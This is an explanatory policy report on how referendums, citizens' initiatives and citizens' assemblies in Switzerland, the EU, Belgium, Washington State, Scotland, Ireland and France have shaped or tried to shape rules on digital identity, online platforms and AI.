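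In 2019 parliament passed a law on an officially recognised electronic identity, a way for people to prove online who they are. The state would have confirmed each person's details, but licensed companies would have issued the identity. The most likely issuer was SwissSign, owned by banks, insurers and state-owned companies such as the post office.

Digital rights groups collected signatures against the Swiss electronic identity law, and 64.4 percent of voters rejected it on 7 March 2021. Surveys after the vote found that the main objections concerned the role of private companies and the protection of personal data. Most opponents weren't against an electronic identity as such.

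Voters in a referendum can only accept or reject a text, so legislators often have to guess what they would have accepted. In this case legislators had little need to guess, because the campaign had concentrated on one feature. Three days after the vote, members of every group in parliament filed identical motions for a state-issued identity.

The second law, which parliament passed in December 2024, addressed most of the earlier objections. A federal office issues the identity, which is free and voluntary. The data stay on the user's phone, and someone buying alcohol can prove they are over 18 without revealing their name. Some of the groups that had fought the first law supported this one.

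Different opponents then forced another vote. They included the youth wing of the SVP, the Pirate Party (which campaigns for digital rights) and groups formed to fight Covid restrictions. Polls a few weeks before the vote put support near 60 percent, but on 28 September 2025 50.4 percent voted yes, a margin of about 21,000 votes out of 2.7 million.

The 2025 vote depended largely on trust in the authorities. People who voted No worried about surveillance and about a voluntary scheme becoming compulsory. In 2021 people had objected to companies holding the data, and in 2025 a different group objected to the state holding it instead. No single design could have satisfied both groups, so a legislature that fixes what voters objected to in one referendum can still nearly lose the next.

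In 2025, Swisscom, the majority state-owned telephone company, gave 30,000 francs to the yes campaign, and opponents complained that a state-controlled company should not take sides. The sum was small by the standards of Californian campaigns. Swiss campaigns that spend more than 50,000 francs must now report their budgets and any donors who gave more than 15,000.

The two votes give some evidence that ordinary voters can make useful decisions about technology. Voters faced a question they could understand, about who should hold proof of a person's identity, and gave an answer that legislators could use. They got their information from the campaigns, the media and a short official booklet, whereas members of the Swiss citizens' assembly on AI heard experts. The booklet also can't keep up with fast-moving events. The editors finished the March 2026 booklet on 26 November 2025, more than three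 months before the vote.

### The Internet Initiative

The Federal Gazette, the government's official journal, published the text of the Internet Initiative on 3 March 2026, and its sponsors have until 3 September 2027 to collect signatures. They want large technology companies to do more against illegal content such as child abuse, fraud and disinformation, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss initiative launched for better protection of internet users*. The entrepreneur Guido Fluri leads the campaign and was interviewed in Jungfer (2026), *Tech corporations make profits, communities pay the price*.

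Like Alastair Mactaggart, who paid for California's privacy initiatives, Fluri made his money in property. He has also used an initiative to bargain with parliament. In 2014 he and his allies submitted signatures for an initiative to create a fund for people whom the authorities had taken from their families as children and placed in homes or on farms. Parliament passed a smaller compensation fund in 2016 as an indirect counter-proposal, and the committee withdrew its initiative.

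This is only partly a citizens' proposal, since most of the 18 committee members are politicians, from the Greens to the SVP, and many sit in parliament, where they could propose a bill. *Zum Schutz der Grundrechte und der Demokratie im digitalen Raum (Internet-Initiative)* (2026) is the Social Democratic Party's (SP) own signature sheet. The committee's breadth still matters because both the SVP and the Liberals (FDP), which partly or wholly oppose the government's platform bill, have legislators on it.

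The Internet-Initiative (2026) would add an Article 93a to the constitution. It covers three groups of companies: communication platforms, search engines, and providers that generate content with automated or AI-based systems. Parliament would have to require them to

- protect people from violations of their fundamental rights;
- prevent the spread of content that contains sexualised violence, incites violence or glorifies it;
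- limit systemic risks of manipulation of democratic decisions, especially through disinformation or algorithms that amplify content;
- protect the population from cybercrime.

Companies would also have to examine reports of violations free of charge, act on them and report publicly on what they did.

Read literally, the AI clause covers a newspaper that uses software to write its weather reports, since the newspaper generates content with an automated system. It doesn't clearly cover a developer that publishes a model for others to download and run, because the people who run the model generate the content. Parliament would have to settle both cases.

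Some of the duties were evidently written with social media in mind. The second duty is about spreading content, and an image generator that makes a violent picture for one customer doesn't necessarily spread it. A fake nude picture of a colleague would not always count as sexualised violence, although the first duty would probably cover it as a violation of the colleague's privacy. In June 2026 the National Council, the lower house of parliament, called for a more direct law that would make AI providers stop their models from generating sexualised deepfakes, and for a body to check compliance (Netzwoche, *Nationalrat fordert Massnahmen gegen sexualisierte KI-Deepfakes*, 2026). The request binds the government only if the upper house agrees.

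The fourth duty could be the most far-reaching for AI developers. Because code is content, a model that writes working attack software for a criminal has arguably helped to endanger the population. Parliament could use this duty to demand safeguards against hacking. Otherwise, the article leaves out what California's frontier law covers. It doesn't require developers to test a model before release, report an escape from a test environment or prevent models from helping with biological weapons.

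#### What parliament would decide

Article 93a leaves most of the hard questions to parliament. It sets no penalties or deadline and names no regulator. It also sets no minimum company size, so in principle a small Swiss start-up would have the same duties as Google. It doesn't specify how officials would enforce the rules against a company with no office in Switzerland, or how far a company must go to "prevent" the spread of a kind of content that users upload constantly. If parliament took "prevent" literally, platforms would have to delete a lot of lawful material, perhaps including scenes from war films.

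One advantage of this vagueness is that Swiss legislators could redefine "AI-based systems" by ordinary law as the technology changes, while the four aims stayed in the constitution. California's Proposition 24 similarly separated purposes from details, but it left the details to an agency, whereas the Swiss article leaves them to parliament, subject to a referendum.

Article 93a's weakness is that hardly anyone could make parliament implement it properly. Swiss courts must generally apply federal laws even if they conflict with the constitution, so a judge couldn't strike down a feeble law for falling short of Article 93a. The duty to examine reports applies directly to companies, and a court might enforce it without a new law, but the court would have no penalties to impose.

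Parliament has weakened an initiative before. On 9 February 2014 voters narrowly approved an SVP initiative that required annual limits on immigration within three years. The limits would have broken a treaty with the European Union, and in December 2016 parliament passed a law without them that mainly gave local jobseekers some priority. The SVP protested but never forced a referendum on the law, because rejecting it would have left the initiative with no implementing law. Supporters of the Internet Initiative could also have to choose between a weak law and none.

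The initiative would have legal force, though perhaps less than its text suggests. Its main effect may come before any vote, through bargaining. The government plans to send its platform bill to parliament by the end of June 2027, about two months before the signatures are due. If Fluri's group delivers them, legislators could strengthen that bill, extend it to AI systems that generate content and offer it as an indirect counter-proposal. Ten of the 18 committee members could then withdraw the initiative and, as in California, the people who signed it would have no say.

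If there is no deal and the signatures are handed in on the last day, parliament would have until March 2030 to consider the initiative, and the government would have until about January 2031 to hold the vote. A law to carry out the article would come after that, so an AI rule that voters first saw in 2026 might not apply to any company before 2032.

### The government's plans for AI

Switzerland has no general law on AI. In February 2025 the Federal Council chose a light approach after considering the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) report *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025). Switzerland would ratify the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. It would also change existing laws, sector by sector where it could, and rely on voluntary commitments for much of the rest. Burkhalter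 explains in *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* that the convention mainly covers state bodies. Switzerland signed it on 27 March 2025.

The bill to implement the convention will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI*, which gives the end of 2026 as the target for consultation. On 28 October 2026 the government reviewed progress and published a survey of what each sector is doing and a set of tools for industries that want to write a voluntary AI code. The consultation on the binding rules has been delayed until spring 2027, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*.

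The three Swiss projects overlap less than their subjects suggest.

| | Platform bill | Internet Initiative | AI convention bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Platforms and search engines, including AI search, that reach 10% of the population | Platforms, search engines and providers that generate content with AI, of any size | Mainly state bodies |
| Legal form | Ordinary law | Constitutional article, with a law to follow | Treaty and ordinary laws |
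| Next step | To parliament by the end of June 2027 | Signatures due 3 September 2027 | Consultation in spring 2027 |
| Popular vote | If opponents collect 50,000 signatures | Required, unless the committee withdraws it | If opponents collect 50,000 signatures |

As things stand, only the initiative would cover a chatbot company with no search engine. None of the three sets safety standards for training frontier models.

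The business federation economiesuisse welcomed the government's approach in *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat*, arguing that existing law needs only specific changes. This is a reasonable position, since companies may withhold products from a country of nine million that writes unusual rules, and Swiss exporters will often have to follow the EU's AI Act anyway. The counter-argument is that voluntary codes do least for the people with the least power to choose, such as a job applicant rejected by software.

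A second dispute concerns the largest models. Geneva will host an international AI summit in June 2027. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, said in July that international governance of AI is good if it is "minimal" (Swissinfo, *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister*, 2026). By October, members of the National Council from every parliamentary group wanted the summit to focus on global AI risks (Schurter, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, 2026). The Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 co-signers went further and asked the government to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty on severe risks from highly capable AI. The Federal Council opposed the motion in November, though it shared some of the concern (Inside IT, *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab*, 2026).

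The second electronic identity law took 39 months from the start of its consultation to the popular vote. At that pace, Swiss voters would decide on the AI bill in the summer of 2030 if opponents demand a referendum. The government therefore has good reason to keep the bill narrow. A law that mostly binds public authorities gives companies little to oppose, although the people who nearly defeated the electronic identity law distrust the authorities more than they distrust companies.

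### The European Citizens' Initiative

The European Citizens' Initiative has far less force than the Swiss popular initiative. It asks the European Commission to propose a law. At least seven organisers living in seven different member states register their proposal and then have a year to collect a million signatures, according to The Brussels Times' *European Citizens' Initiative turns 15, drives EU law with 20 million voices*. They must also reach a minimum number of signatures, based on each state's size, in at least seven states. If they succeed, the Commission must reply and give its reasons, but it may decline to act, as the EU's highest court confirmed in 2019.

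A million people is about 0.2 percent of the EU's population, a much lower share than Switzerland requires, but few campaigns collect that many signatures. In 2026 the Commission answered only the fourteenth successful initiative, a request to stop publishers from making old video games unplayable, which collected over 1.29 million valid signatures, as the European Commission reported. A successful European initiative gets its organisers only a letter and a hearing, whereas a Swiss one with a tenth as many signatures goes to a binding vote unless the organisers withdraw it or parliament rules the text invalid.

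Reclaim Your Face was the best-known attempt to use the European Citizens' Initiative on AI. The campaign, coordinated by the digital rights network EDRi, called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, such as the use of facial recognition cameras to identify everyone who walks through a station. It began collecting signatures in February 2021 and ended in 2022 with about 80,000, 8 percent of the one million it needed, so the Commission never had to answer it.

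Yet the EU's AI Act, which legislators agreed on in December 2023, contains some of what the campaign wanted. It bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras, and it restricts live facial recognition by police in public places. Police may still use it to look for missing people, prevent terrorist attacks or find suspects in serious crimes. They may also use facial recognition on recorded footage under looser conditions.

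It is hard to judge how much of this the campaign achieved. The Commission published its first draft in April 2021, two months after signature collection began, and that draft already included a partial ban on live recognition. The EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban that June. The European Parliament voted for a much stricter ban in 2023, which national governments then weakened in negotiations. The campaign probably helped keep the subject in front of members of the Parliament, who could change the text. But it did so through ordinary lobbying and publicity, and the formal procedure did little more than provide an occasion for them.

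Successful initiatives have occasionally influenced EU law. A campaign for a right to water helped bring about stricter drinking water rules in 2020. But results can take years. Campaigners against animal testing for cosmetics had collected enough signatures by early 2023, and in June 2026 the Commission presented a roadmap for phasing out animal tests of chemicals, which is not yet law.

Two current European Citizens' Initiatives concern the same questions as the Swiss votes. In July 2026 the Commission registered one demanding that digital identity and age checks for online services stay voluntary and protect privacy, according to the European Commission's *Commission concludes eligibility checks for two European citizens' initiatives* (2026). On 6 October it registered the other, "Creation of a European Digital Space (.IA) for Sovereign AI Governance". Registration only means that a proposal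 meets the formal requirements. The Commission considers the merits if the organisers collect a million signatures, as Giannetti (2026) noted about an earlier initiative in *European Commission registers citizens' initiative on ethics and integrity in political parties*.

The organisers of the AI initiative have six months to start collecting signatures and a year from then to finish. Once national authorities have checked the signatures, the Commission has six months to reply. If each step takes the full time allowed, the reply will come in late 2028 or early 2029. Even a favourable reply would only start the EU's normal legislative process, which took three years for the AI Act.

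## Citizens' assemblies on AI in Belgium, Switzerland and Washington State

The members of a citizens' assembly write its proposals themselves, whereas the organisers of a European Citizens' Initiative write their proposal before asking anyone to support it. Belgium held an assembly on AI in 2024, French-speaking Switzerland in 2025 and Snohomish County, Washington, in 2026. None could make law, but their texts are good evidence of how ordinary people handle the subject when they have time to study it.

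### Who organised them

Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, chose AI as the theme and ran the panel while Belgium held the six-month presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws. The ministry hired three firms, including Missions Publiques, a consultancy that had organised earlier EU panels. The Belgian Presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) describes the method.

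EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, organised the Swiss assembly through its AI Center, together with the University of Geneva. No government commissioned it. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the centre and the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz as the funders.

Snohomish County lies north of Seattle and has about 870,000 people. The nonprofit Civic Genius was looking for places to hold citizens' assemblies, and the county council voted 3 to 1 in July 2025 to use an assembly, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026). Councilmembers Nate Nehring, a Republican, and Jared Mead, a Democrat, suggested AI as the subject, partly because opinion on it didn't yet follow party lines. Reporters had also found that officials in nearby cities were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft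 policy. Five foundations paid for the assembly, according to Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*.

| | Belgium | French-speaking Switzerland | Snohomish County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Three weekends, February to April 2024 | Two weekends, November 2025 | Three weekends, May and June 2026 |
| Question | How AI should develop in Europe, its risks and opportunities, and what governments and companies should focus on for five years | Left open; members chose five issues | How the county should use AI to make services more effective and efficient |
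| Letters sent | 16,200 | 7,000 | 15,000 |
| Volunteers | 1,170 (7.2%) | 177 (2.5%) | No figure given |
| Members | 60, of whom three dropped out | 40 | 40 chosen, 32 came, 29 finished |
| Approval | Vote on each message, nearly unanimous | Votes to settle disagreements | Anonymous vote, 80% needed |
| Result | Nine "key messages" | 20 proposals | 35 recommendations |

Of the 734 people who answered the Swiss questionnaire, 11.2 percent placed themselves on the political right, compared with only 6.8 percent of those willing to attend. Volunteers were also more likely to have a degree. The organisers used a weighted lottery to correct for this, which raised the share on the right to 8.1 percent. They had also asked all respondents for their views on AI, but didn't use the answers to balance the draw.

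In Belgium the organisers sent half the invitations to socially and economically disadvantaged people, who volunteer less often. They paid each member €320 and provided child care, as well as hotel rooms for those who lived far away. Snohomish members got $500 and child care, but 11 of the 40 still dropped out or never came. People who leave are rarely a random sample, so the final 29 were probably less representative than the 40 originally chosen. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* still describes the assembly as 40 residents.

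### Testing the recommendations

An official who receives a recommendation needs to know what it requires, whether it would work and whether the law already provides for it.

The Belgian panel asked the EU to treat deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) as high-risk under the AI Act instead of low-risk. This specific request would change the law, since the 2024 Act mostly just requires people to disclose that such content is artificial. But it fits the Act badly, because the high-risk rules mainly cover systems built for sensitive purposes, such as sorting job applicants, and make their developers assess risks and keep records. Someone who uses a downloaded model to make a fake nude of a classmate won't do either. The panel also asked for quick penalties and an accessible procedure for victims, which would help the classmate more.

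The Belgian panel also wanted the EU to be able to check the data that companies train AI models on, and to force companies to withdraw systems that break European rules. The AI Act already gives authorities both powers, at least for high-risk systems, though the members seem to have thought these ideas were newer than they were. The organisers had presented the Act to them four weeks before they finished their text. The panel's proposed eco-label for AI applications would be new, because the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy use for regulators but not for the public. A label is also much more practical than the panel's proposal to assess every use of AI against a list of criteria.

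The Swiss members proposed a label, "Swiss valid", to certify that a person had made a work. It would rely on an encrypted digital signature, perhaps recorded on a blockchain (a shared record that is very hard to alter). Such a signature can prove who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not how the file was made. A novelist could paste in a chapter from a chatbot and sign it. The label could still discourage false claims if the law punished them, but inspectors would need other ways to detect them.

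Another Swiss proposal would tax providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. If a Geneva bank replaces 200 clerks with one company's software running on another company's model, the proposal doesn't specify which company owes the tax. Officials would also have to distinguish job losses caused by AI from those caused by a merger or a bad year. The proposed federal office for AI would be much easier to set up, and it would depart from the government's preference for working sector by sector. Under the members' proposal, the office would write a strategy but have no powers over companies.

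The Snohomish recommendations come closest to usable law. One would require a county employee to review any algorithmic result that harms a resident and to offer an appeal. It would also cover tools that only advise, whereas California's privacy rules apply only when software replaces human judgment. The council would have to define harm, though, or staff might spend time rechecking trivial cases.

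Members had more trouble setting a number. One group wanted the county to drop any system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15 percent of the time, and others preferred about 5 percent, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). If 100 of 10,000 benefit claims were fraudulent, a program that approved every claim would be wrong 1 percent of the time and would pass either test without catching any fraud. The audit recommendation quoted by Greene Barrett avoids this problem because it sets no error limit. It would make the county audit riskier systems on a different schedule from safer ones and report on their accuracy, reliability and efficiency.

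The members also asked for an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees, which would classify each system by risk and plan the audits. A state task force had already voted for a permanent advisory body on AI on 24 April, a week before the assembly first met, according to the Washington Attorney General's Office (2026). The county board would have a more definite job than the state body, because it would classify the county's own systems rather than advise the state.

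One of the more contentious proposals, that the county should not use AI to replace a whole department or type of job, got 79 percent and so failed under the 80 percent rule. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the number needed. A high threshold favours recommendations that few people oppose, such as telling callers that they are talking to a machine. The final report listed proposals with majority support below 80 percent in a separate category.

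The quality of the texts probably depended more on the question than on the members. Snohomish members were asked about one county's services, while the Belgians had to cover all of AI in Europe in the same number of days. The Belgian organisers also wanted a broad vision, because technical recommendations might soon go out of date, and they deliberately left out any explanation of how AI works. One member said the panel had little to say about economics because its members knew less about the subject.

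#### Frontier models

None of the three assemblies made a recommendation specifically about frontier models. The Belgian panel wanted global agreements on AI, comparing them to treaties on nuclear weapons and landmines, but meant them to cover ethics, climate impact and social justice. It didn't ask for tests before release or for a plan in case a model escapes its developer's control. Snohomish County has no authority over the companies that train such models, so the question put to its assembly didn't cover them.

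It is harder to explain why none of the Swiss proposals would limit AI systems' ability to make decisions by themselves, since the members called for such limits in the preamble. In the survey, 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, a larger share than worried about job losses. The members also heard about the data, computing power and energy that AI development needs. On the third day they cut eight groups of issues to five, merging some and setting one aside. The EPFL AI Center doesn't identify the group they set aside, so outsiders can't tell whether loss of control was among the eight.

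### How members' views changed

The Belgian organisers gave members the same questionnaire before and after the panel, with answers on a five-point scale. Average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, while worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, even though the first of the panel's nine messages warns of rising unemployment and lost pay. Members also became more confident that people chosen by lottery can deal with complex issues (3.8 to 4.4), but their trust in the Belgian government and EU institutions hardly changed.

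The 39 members who answered the Swiss exit survey also reported a more favourable view of AI, and the change was statistically significant. The Belgian panel had no comparison group, so outside events could have caused some of the shift there. The questionnaires measured attitudes, and nobody tested whether members could explain what a language model does or what the AI Act requires.

The evidence from Snohomish is anecdotal. Hillary Moralez, who had hoped to stop the county from using AI at all, came to see its value for services such as translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who had come to promote AI, said he now thought more about its social effects. Mead told Greene Barrett that the members probably knew more about AI than any of the councillors who would vote on their recommendations.

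### Capture through the question, the speakers and the facilitators

Trust may have risen because members found AI less dangerous than they had feared, or because the organisers chose reassuring speakers. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, suspect the second explanation in Belgium. The two Brussels researchers attended every weekend of the panel but could follow only the French-speaking working groups.

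Their first complaint is that asking how AI should develop in Europe assumes that it should, and the organisers stressed that Europe was behind the United States and China. The Snohomish question also assumed that the county would use AI. One member asked, "Why are we here?" when the group saw how much AI the county already used, including licence-plate cameras and a tool that assists emergency call operators.

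Facilitators then decide what counts as relevant to the question. In Snohomish, Jessica Rhodes wanted to discuss the environmental impact of data centres and called the facilitators "very dismissive". Jillian Youngblood, who runs Civic Genius, told KNKX that the facilitators had to focus on what the county directly controls. But the county has some control over where developers build. Less than three weeks after the assembly's last meeting, the council suspended data centre development for at least six months (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental proposals in their own time, and the facilitators agreed to print them as an appendix.

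Petit and Oleart's most serious evidence concerns the speakers. The Belgian panel heard from more than 40 experts, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, but none from trade unions or critical digital rights groups. The organisers were worried by how critical of AI members had been in the early sessions, so they changed the last session's line-up to "re-balance" it, although no speaker had attacked the technology outright. A moderator also cut off a member who asked why speakers on military AI had discussed Ukraine but not Israel.

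The panel had an oversight committee, which advised on the method and met four times. But one of the committee's seven members worked for Microsoft, and the suggested reading included books by Microsoft's president and the head of its AI division. Other safeguards were better, as the organisers excluded politicians and party employees from the lottery and let panel members choose the themes before experts responded to them.

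Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel gave democratic cover to policies that large technology companies had already shaped. Their account of the procedure is detailed and hard to dismiss, but the panel's text only partly supports their conclusion. Members called AI monopolies a danger to democracy, proposed taxing profits from the use of AI, and wanted stricter rules on deepfakes than the EU had just agreed. Technology companies probably wanted none of this. The panel also called for more investment and faster innovation, as the industry did, and nobody knows whether it would have done so if it had heard from a union.

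The Swiss assembly had a simpler conflict of interest. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center helped organise it, gave the introductory lecture, which included Swiss AI initiatives, and spoke again the next day. The members later asked for lasting public funding for AI research, citing as examples EPFL and Apertus, an open language model that EPFL helped build. They also heard from Olga Baranova of the advocacy group CH++ and from two members of parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens.

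Members rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but a good lecture can influence people without making them feel pushed. They might well have asked for the money anyway. In the survey, 57 percent of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, while 10 percent trusted technology companies to do so.

The Snohomish county executive kept its own staff out of the assembly to protect the assembly's independence. Nehring had recommended sending people from the IT department, and several members wanted to question the officials whose work they were writing rules for. But the speakers included a city councillor who works for Dell and the head of Civic Marketplace, a government purchasing company that also sponsored Greene Barrett's favourable article about the assembly. FIDE North America, the independent evaluator, also has a conflict of interest because it advised on the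 design, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*. Anonymous voting was a sounder safeguard, since members could reject a popular idea without their neighbours knowing.

### Edinburgh's invited stakeholders

In the spring of 2026, the University of Edinburgh held a one-day stakeholder assembly of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public. Participants were not chosen by lottery. The university's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* includes the assembly's recommendations.

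People who work with a system can often write more precise rules for it. The Edinburgh participants wanted any private company seeking health service data in Scotland to face a legal test that weighed the benefit to society, commerce and science. Most of what the Belgian and Swiss members wrote was vaguer.

But whoever writes the guest list has a lot of influence over the result. The Edinburgh report called for long-term funding to match the status of Britain's national supercomputer, which the university hosts. It also recommended a permanent citizens' assembly on AI, and a professor of democratic innovation designed the event. Both may be good ideas, but they are also what one would expect the hosts to recommend. A lottery doesn't remove the hosts' influence, as the EPFL case shows, but it prevents them from choosing who votes.

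### What officials did with the results

The Belgian panel came too late to influence the AI Act, because EU negotiators had agreed the Act before the panel first met. The organisers hoped the panel would inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, and presented its results to politicians and companies on 25 May 2024, according to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024). Belgian and European officials gave feedback at the event, but had no duty to act on the panel's nine messages. The members had written that "the job is not finished" and asked for a proper follow-up.

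The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* presents the Swiss proposals as a "compass" for policymakers. No government had commissioned them, so none had to reply. They came out in February 2026, early enough to be used in the consultation on Switzerland's AI bill in spring 2027.

Snohomish members had the best prospect of a real answer. The county council had passed a resolution supporting the assembly, and in July it recognised the members' work, according to Richmond (2026) in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*. Councillors were to hold public hearings and then explain which recommendations they would and wouldn't adopt, and why. Mead expected the council to amend some and reject others, but said he would be disappointed "if we just look at these policy recommendations and file them away", according to Sanford (2026) in *Citizens work together to come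 up with their county's AI policies*.

The council can adopt, rewrite or ignore any of the 35 recommendations. Some, such as telling residents when they are talking to a machine, would cost little. The oversight board would test the council's commitment more, because it would need money and would let outsiders judge tools that county departments have already bought.

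## Connecting assemblies to binding decisions: Ireland, France and Oregon

Snohomish County's councillors owe their assembly an explanation, but they don't have to adopt its recommendations. Ireland, France and Oregon have each tried to tie deliberation by randomly chosen citizens more closely to a binding decision. Irish governments have held referenda on questions that an assembly had studied, a French president promised to pass on an assembly's proposals unfiltered, and Oregon printed citizen panels' findings in its official voters' guide.

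### Ireland's abortion vote

From 1983 Ireland's constitution gave an unborn child a right to life equal to its mother's, which ruled out abortion in nearly every case. Only a referendum can change the constitution, and the large parties didn't want to lead on abortion. In 2016 the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 members and a chair, the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy. Abortion was the first of its five subjects.

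The members spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017, hearing from doctors, lawyers, ethicists and campaigners on both sides. In the final ballots, 87 percent voted against keeping the constitutional clause as it stood, and 64 percent voted to allow abortion for any reason, most of them only up to a set week of pregnancy.

A parliamentary committee then reviewed the recommendations in public and narrowed them, accepting abortion on request up to 12 weeks but rejecting a proposal to allow it later for social and economic reasons. Before the vote, the government published an outline of the law it would introduce, so people could see what a yes vote would lead to. On 25 May 2018, 66.4 percent voted yes, on a turnout of 64 percent.

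The assembly probably influenced politicians more than voters. In an exit poll for the national broadcaster, about three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote. But legislators who had expected the country to accept only small changes now had evidence that a cross-section of the public would support much larger ones after hearing both sides.

Since the referendum, legislators have been able to regulate abortion by ordinary law. In June 2026 they debated a bill to end the three-day wait that the 2018 law requires. The Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, told the Dáil (lower house) that he would vote to send the bill to committee (Oireachtas, 2026). An AI rule set by ordinary law would be easier to update than one detailed in the constitution.

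### The referenda that failed

A later assembly, on gender equality, met in 2020 and 2021. It recommended replacing a constitutional clause about a woman's "life within the home" with a duty on the state to support care at home and in the wider community. It also recommended that the constitution protect families that aren't based on marriage. A cross-party committee drafted wording for both changes, but the government wrote its own.

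The government's care clause said the state would "strive to support" care within families, which some carers and disability campaigners thought too weak. It also left out the wider community. The family clause covered "durable relationships", a phrase ministers struggled to define. On 8 March 2024, 67.7 percent of voters rejected the family amendment and 73.9 percent rejected the one on care.

An opinion piece in The Journal blames the 2024 defeat on the government's rewording, which it says dismayed even parliamentarians who wanted the constitution changed. This is plausible, but nobody tested the committee's wording on voters, and turnout was only 44 percent. Legislators had also altered the abortion proposals before the 2018 referendum, which passed easily, but that time the committee had argued its changes in public and voters had seen the law that would follow. In 2024 voters had to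 guess how courts would read "strive" and "durable".

In a foreword to Ratio's *Citizens' Assemblies and Deliberative Democracy* (2026), Ireland's ambassador to London still praises the assemblies as an effective way to tackle difficult questions. But the government has set up none since the 2024 referendum defeats, and its 2025 programme doesn't promise any, according to The Journal.

### Ireland's proposed assembly on AI

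The Oireachtas committee on AI has asked for an assembly twice. Its first interim report, in December 2025, made 85 recommendations, including a Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence, Digitalisation and Technology, according to RTÉ's *Committee calls for 'immediate, coordinated, all-of-Government approach' to AI*. Its second, on 9 June 2026, repeated the call. James Geoghegan, the committee's vice chair and a member of the governing party Fine Gael, argued that AI would change every sector at once and that earlier assemblies had "generated real momentum for action", according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He also cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could affect up to 40 percent of Irish jobs, but acknowledged that nobody yet knows whether the effect will be good or bad.

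A week later Martin answered 20 questions in the Dáil on the government's AI strategy without mentioning an assembly. He had instead proposed a forum where the government, trade unions and employers would discuss AI's effects on work. On AI more generally, he said he saw no reason not to consult young people, as the government had done on child poverty.

The government's plans became firmer in October. Martin was to lead a group of ministers on AI regulation and the technology's effects (The Irish Times, *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee*, 2026), and the workplace forum was launched (The Irish Times, *AI will not bring about 'displacement' in public service, says Taoiseach*, 2026). On 3 November Geoghegan was still proposing an assembly (The Irish Times, *Fine Gael considers 'AI dividend tax credit' for businesses*, 2026). Some members of the Oireachtas AI committee reportedly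 tried to weaken one of its reports (Brennan, *Oireachtas committee members 'sought to water down report on artificial intelligence'*, 2026).

The workplace forum has an advantage over an assembly because its members can make commitments. In the June debate a deputy raised the case of Covalen, a contractor for Meta that had made 720 workers redundant, blamed AI for 540 of those losses and refused to meet their union. Employers and unions could agree on how companies should handle such cases, whereas 99 people chosen by lottery could only make recommendations. But the forum has no seat for a pupil whose school uses AI to mark essays, or a patient whose hospital uses it to read scans.

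Cost is a weak objection, since the 2016 to 2018 assembly cost about €2.05 million for all five subjects, according to the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025). The government would not need to pass a law either, because both houses can set up an assembly by resolution.

A better objection is that Ireland controls only part of the subject. The government published a 139-section AI bill in June 2026, but Lynch and Davis (2026) explain in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* that the bill creates no duties for companies that build or use AI. Those duties come directly from the EU's AI Act. The bill sets up an Irish AI office, names the authorities that will enforce the Act and provides for fines. If an assembly voted to license frontier models, the government could only argue for the idea in Brussels. Even a referendum wouldn't help, because EU law takes precedence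 over the Irish constitution.

An Irish assembly would therefore do better with a narrower question than the committee's. It could consider how schools, hospitals and welfare offices use AI, what the state should do for people who lose their jobs, or how much electricity data centres should get. None of these needs a constitutional change, so no referendum would follow and legislators could shelve the report. When a deputy, Marc Ó Cathasaigh, asked how to prevent assembly reports from being shelved, the Taoiseach at the time replied that many recommendations had become policy but that nothing obliged the government or parliament to accept them all (Ó Cathasaigh, *Citizens' Assembly on Education*).

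Ireland has already held a smaller exercise on AI. In 2022 a National Youth Assembly presented recommendations to Dara Calleary, a junior minister, according to the Department of Enterprise's *National Youth Assembly on Artificial Intelligence Report*. A minister can acknowledge such a report without acting on it. A commitment to debate each recommendation in the Dáil by a fixed date would require little and make the recommendations harder to ignore.

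### France's unfiltered promise

President Emmanuel Macron made a much larger commitment in April 2019, after months of "yellow vest" protests that began over a fuel tax. He announced a Citizens' Convention on Climate and promised to submit its proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to apply them directly by regulation.

The convention's 150 members, chosen by lottery, met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020. Their task was to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". The members produced 149 proposals. Lawyers helped them turn their ideas into draft legal text, which the Belgian and Swiss AI assemblies had no lawyers to do.

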